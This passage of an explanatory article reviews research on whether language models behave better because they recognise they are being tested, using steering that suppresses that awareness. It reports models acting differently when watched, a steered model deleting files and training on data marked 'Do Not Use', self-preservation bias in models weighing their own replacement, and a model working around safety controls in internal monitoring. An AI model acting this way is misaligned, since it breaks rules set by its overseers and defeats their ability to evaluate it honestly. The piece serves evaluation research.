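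Misbehavior rose in the two tests that the model usually explicitly recognized as tests, and stayed at zero in the one it rarely recognized this way. One would expect this if suppression works by removing awareness, although the three tests also differ in other ways.

Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without it. Sonnet 4's rate was about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage. Awareness of being tested therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement between the two models, unless much of that awareness survived the suppression. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing some directions raised misbehavior on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate.

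Anthropic also tried weaker steering in longer conversations, in which another AI model simulated the user and the environment. Suppressing either of two directions increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. In one case it trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use," and wrote that this violated the stated policy.

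### Later Claude models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview in 2026. The researchers suppressed three directions, one each for recognizing a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and acting differently under observation. They built the control directions from pairs of neutral sentences, one about a train arriving at a station and the other about a train leaving.

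Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The result for Mythos 5 in June 2026 was much the same. Anthropic reports "modest increases" in several categories of misaligned behavior when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had, but that awareness had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

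In a related experiment on Mythos 5, Anthropic steered against the model's awareness of graders, the programs or models that score its work during training. This changed how the model presented its code but had little effect on the code itself. The model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Anthropic then rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, without steering the model. The same habits became less common, but awareness of graders fell only modestly, so something else in the original prompts must also have encouraged those habits.

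### A study in which suppression did not raise the bias

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that had better average scores. Each model considered the same scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often each model favored itself both times. A model that judged only the evidence would almost never do this, but most models did it in more than 40% of scenarios.

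If models had been hiding this bias because they recognized a test, suppressing awareness should have increased it. The researchers steered two open models in both directions:

| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

The bias did not rise in either model, but there may have been little awareness to suppress. A keyword search found mentions of a test in only about 1% of their responses before steering, though it would have missed any unspoken awareness. Strengthening awareness in the Llama model lowered the bias by almost 17 points, so awareness can affect the results of this test.

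The Qwen result is hard to interpret because the model's bias fell whichever way the researchers steered. Steering could have disturbed the model, or the drop could be noise, since the unsteered score had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Steering Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been more informative, because it mentioned tests in 9.4% of its responses and showed a bias of only 12.7%, but Migliarini and colleagues could not steer it.

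Their finding is consistent with the Claude results, since suppression also had little effect on self-preservation in Mythos Preview. Suppression may matter more for some kinds of misbehavior than for others. Other research is also mixed. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which steering test awareness changed safety-related behavior in different directions in different models. In another study they describe, adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning had little or no effect.

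### What else the directions may carry

A direction that represents awareness of being tested may also represent something else. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions for Sonnet 4.5 could combine awareness with good behavior, in which case suppressing them would make the model behave worse even if awareness of the test had no effect. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad conduct and the features did not seem to represent ethics. That reasoning is less convincing for a feature labeled "rationalism and AI safety" and for one of the later directions used on Mythos Preview, which came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching.

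Sycophancy may be another reason models respond to signs of a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models may be trying to meet researchers' expectations. They wrote requests in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users, and told models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, if they suspected a test. Strengthening sycophancy features in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made it better at telling the two styles apart, by about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did.

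A more sycophantic model might follow the instruction about type hints more carefully, which would raise its score without any change in awareness. A second experiment partly avoids this problem because the models learned the link between type hints and tests from training documents, so they needed no instruction. Further training on sycophantic answers then improved detection in three of four models, with weaker evidence for the fourth.

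Baek and colleagues did not suppress any features, so they did not show that the Claude experiments removed sycophancy. But if awareness and sycophancy share directions, suppressing awareness could change how a model responds to anyone's expectations, including ordinary users'. A rise in misbehavior would then be a poor guide to how the unsteered model treats those users.

It is also hard to tell whether suppression has removed a model's awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found directions in six open models that separated test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. A prompt's score for how test-like it looked along these directions barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Steering toward real use, tried in four models, did not reliably reduce such mentions, which were already very rare.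 Strong steering made some answers empty or degenerate.

### Dependence on the test or disturbance by the steering

The random controls are evidence against a general disturbance, but steering along the chosen directions could still do damage of its own. Anthropic suggests that the model may have deleted the files because steering pushed it to take every available action without considering the ethics, or because steering weakened its reasoning. The steered model did not reason aloud about the deletion, which is unusual even for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios. In the forbidden data case, by contrast, the model stated the rule before breaking it, so it had not lost track of the rule.

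Anthropic also examined 1,000 honeypot responses that the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 produced without steering. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of the awareness features predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. This link is weak, but steering cannot have caused it.

The evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5's good scores depended partly on recognizing tests, although nobody can say how much. This need not involve deception, since, as Anthropic points out, recognizing a test could simply remind a model of its ethical principles. For Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the modest increases in misbehavior suggest that most of the good behavior did not depend on test awareness, provided that suppression removed most of that awareness.

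More realistic tests would help distinguish between the two explanations. Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested in scenarios based on real coding sessions, although by two of the three measures it still showed more than in the sessions themselves. If a realistic version of a test raised misbehavior as much as suppression did, steering could not explain that increase. Developers could also check whether the steered model was less careful on harmless tasks, and whether it deliberated less, as Mythos Preview did when steered toward positive emotions.

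### Test scores after a feature-level fix

If a developer suppresses a feature linked to deception and the model then passes a test for deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognizing the test. In the second case, the score would improve without helping users. Conversely, a fix for sycophancy might also make the model less likely to recognize tests, and its score could then get worse even though its behavior in real use had improved.

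To check whether a change in test awareness explains a fixed model's better results, the developer can measure awareness before and after the fix, then run the test on both versions with awareness suppressed. If the fixed model still does better, that explanation is less likely. The check is imperfect because steering against awareness could interact with the fix.

A clean result would be evidence only about the situations the test includes. Anthropic's automated tests did not clearly show how serious the reckless actions of early versions of Mythos Preview could be, because long sessions on networked computers were hard to reproduce. The company saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with those early versions. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested would not have revealed the problem in tests that left those situations out.

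Developers therefore also need to count misbehavior in real use. If they review *n* sessions and find none, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below:

3 / n

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions, and reviewers would have to be able to spot the behavior. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, in which the model worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Such counts measure the outcome directly but include only what the monitoring detects. With counts from many versions of a model, developers could check whether better test scores predict fewer incidents, as researchers checked whether bone density predicted fractures.

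This is hardest for the most dangerous situations, which have few or no real examples. Anthropic has no reliable source of real transcripts with stakes as high as those in its most extreme tests, so it cannot tell whether Mythos 5 would also suspect a test in a real situation that serious. If the model would, its behavior in those tests could be a fair guide to what it would really do, and suppressing that suspicion would make the tests less realistic.
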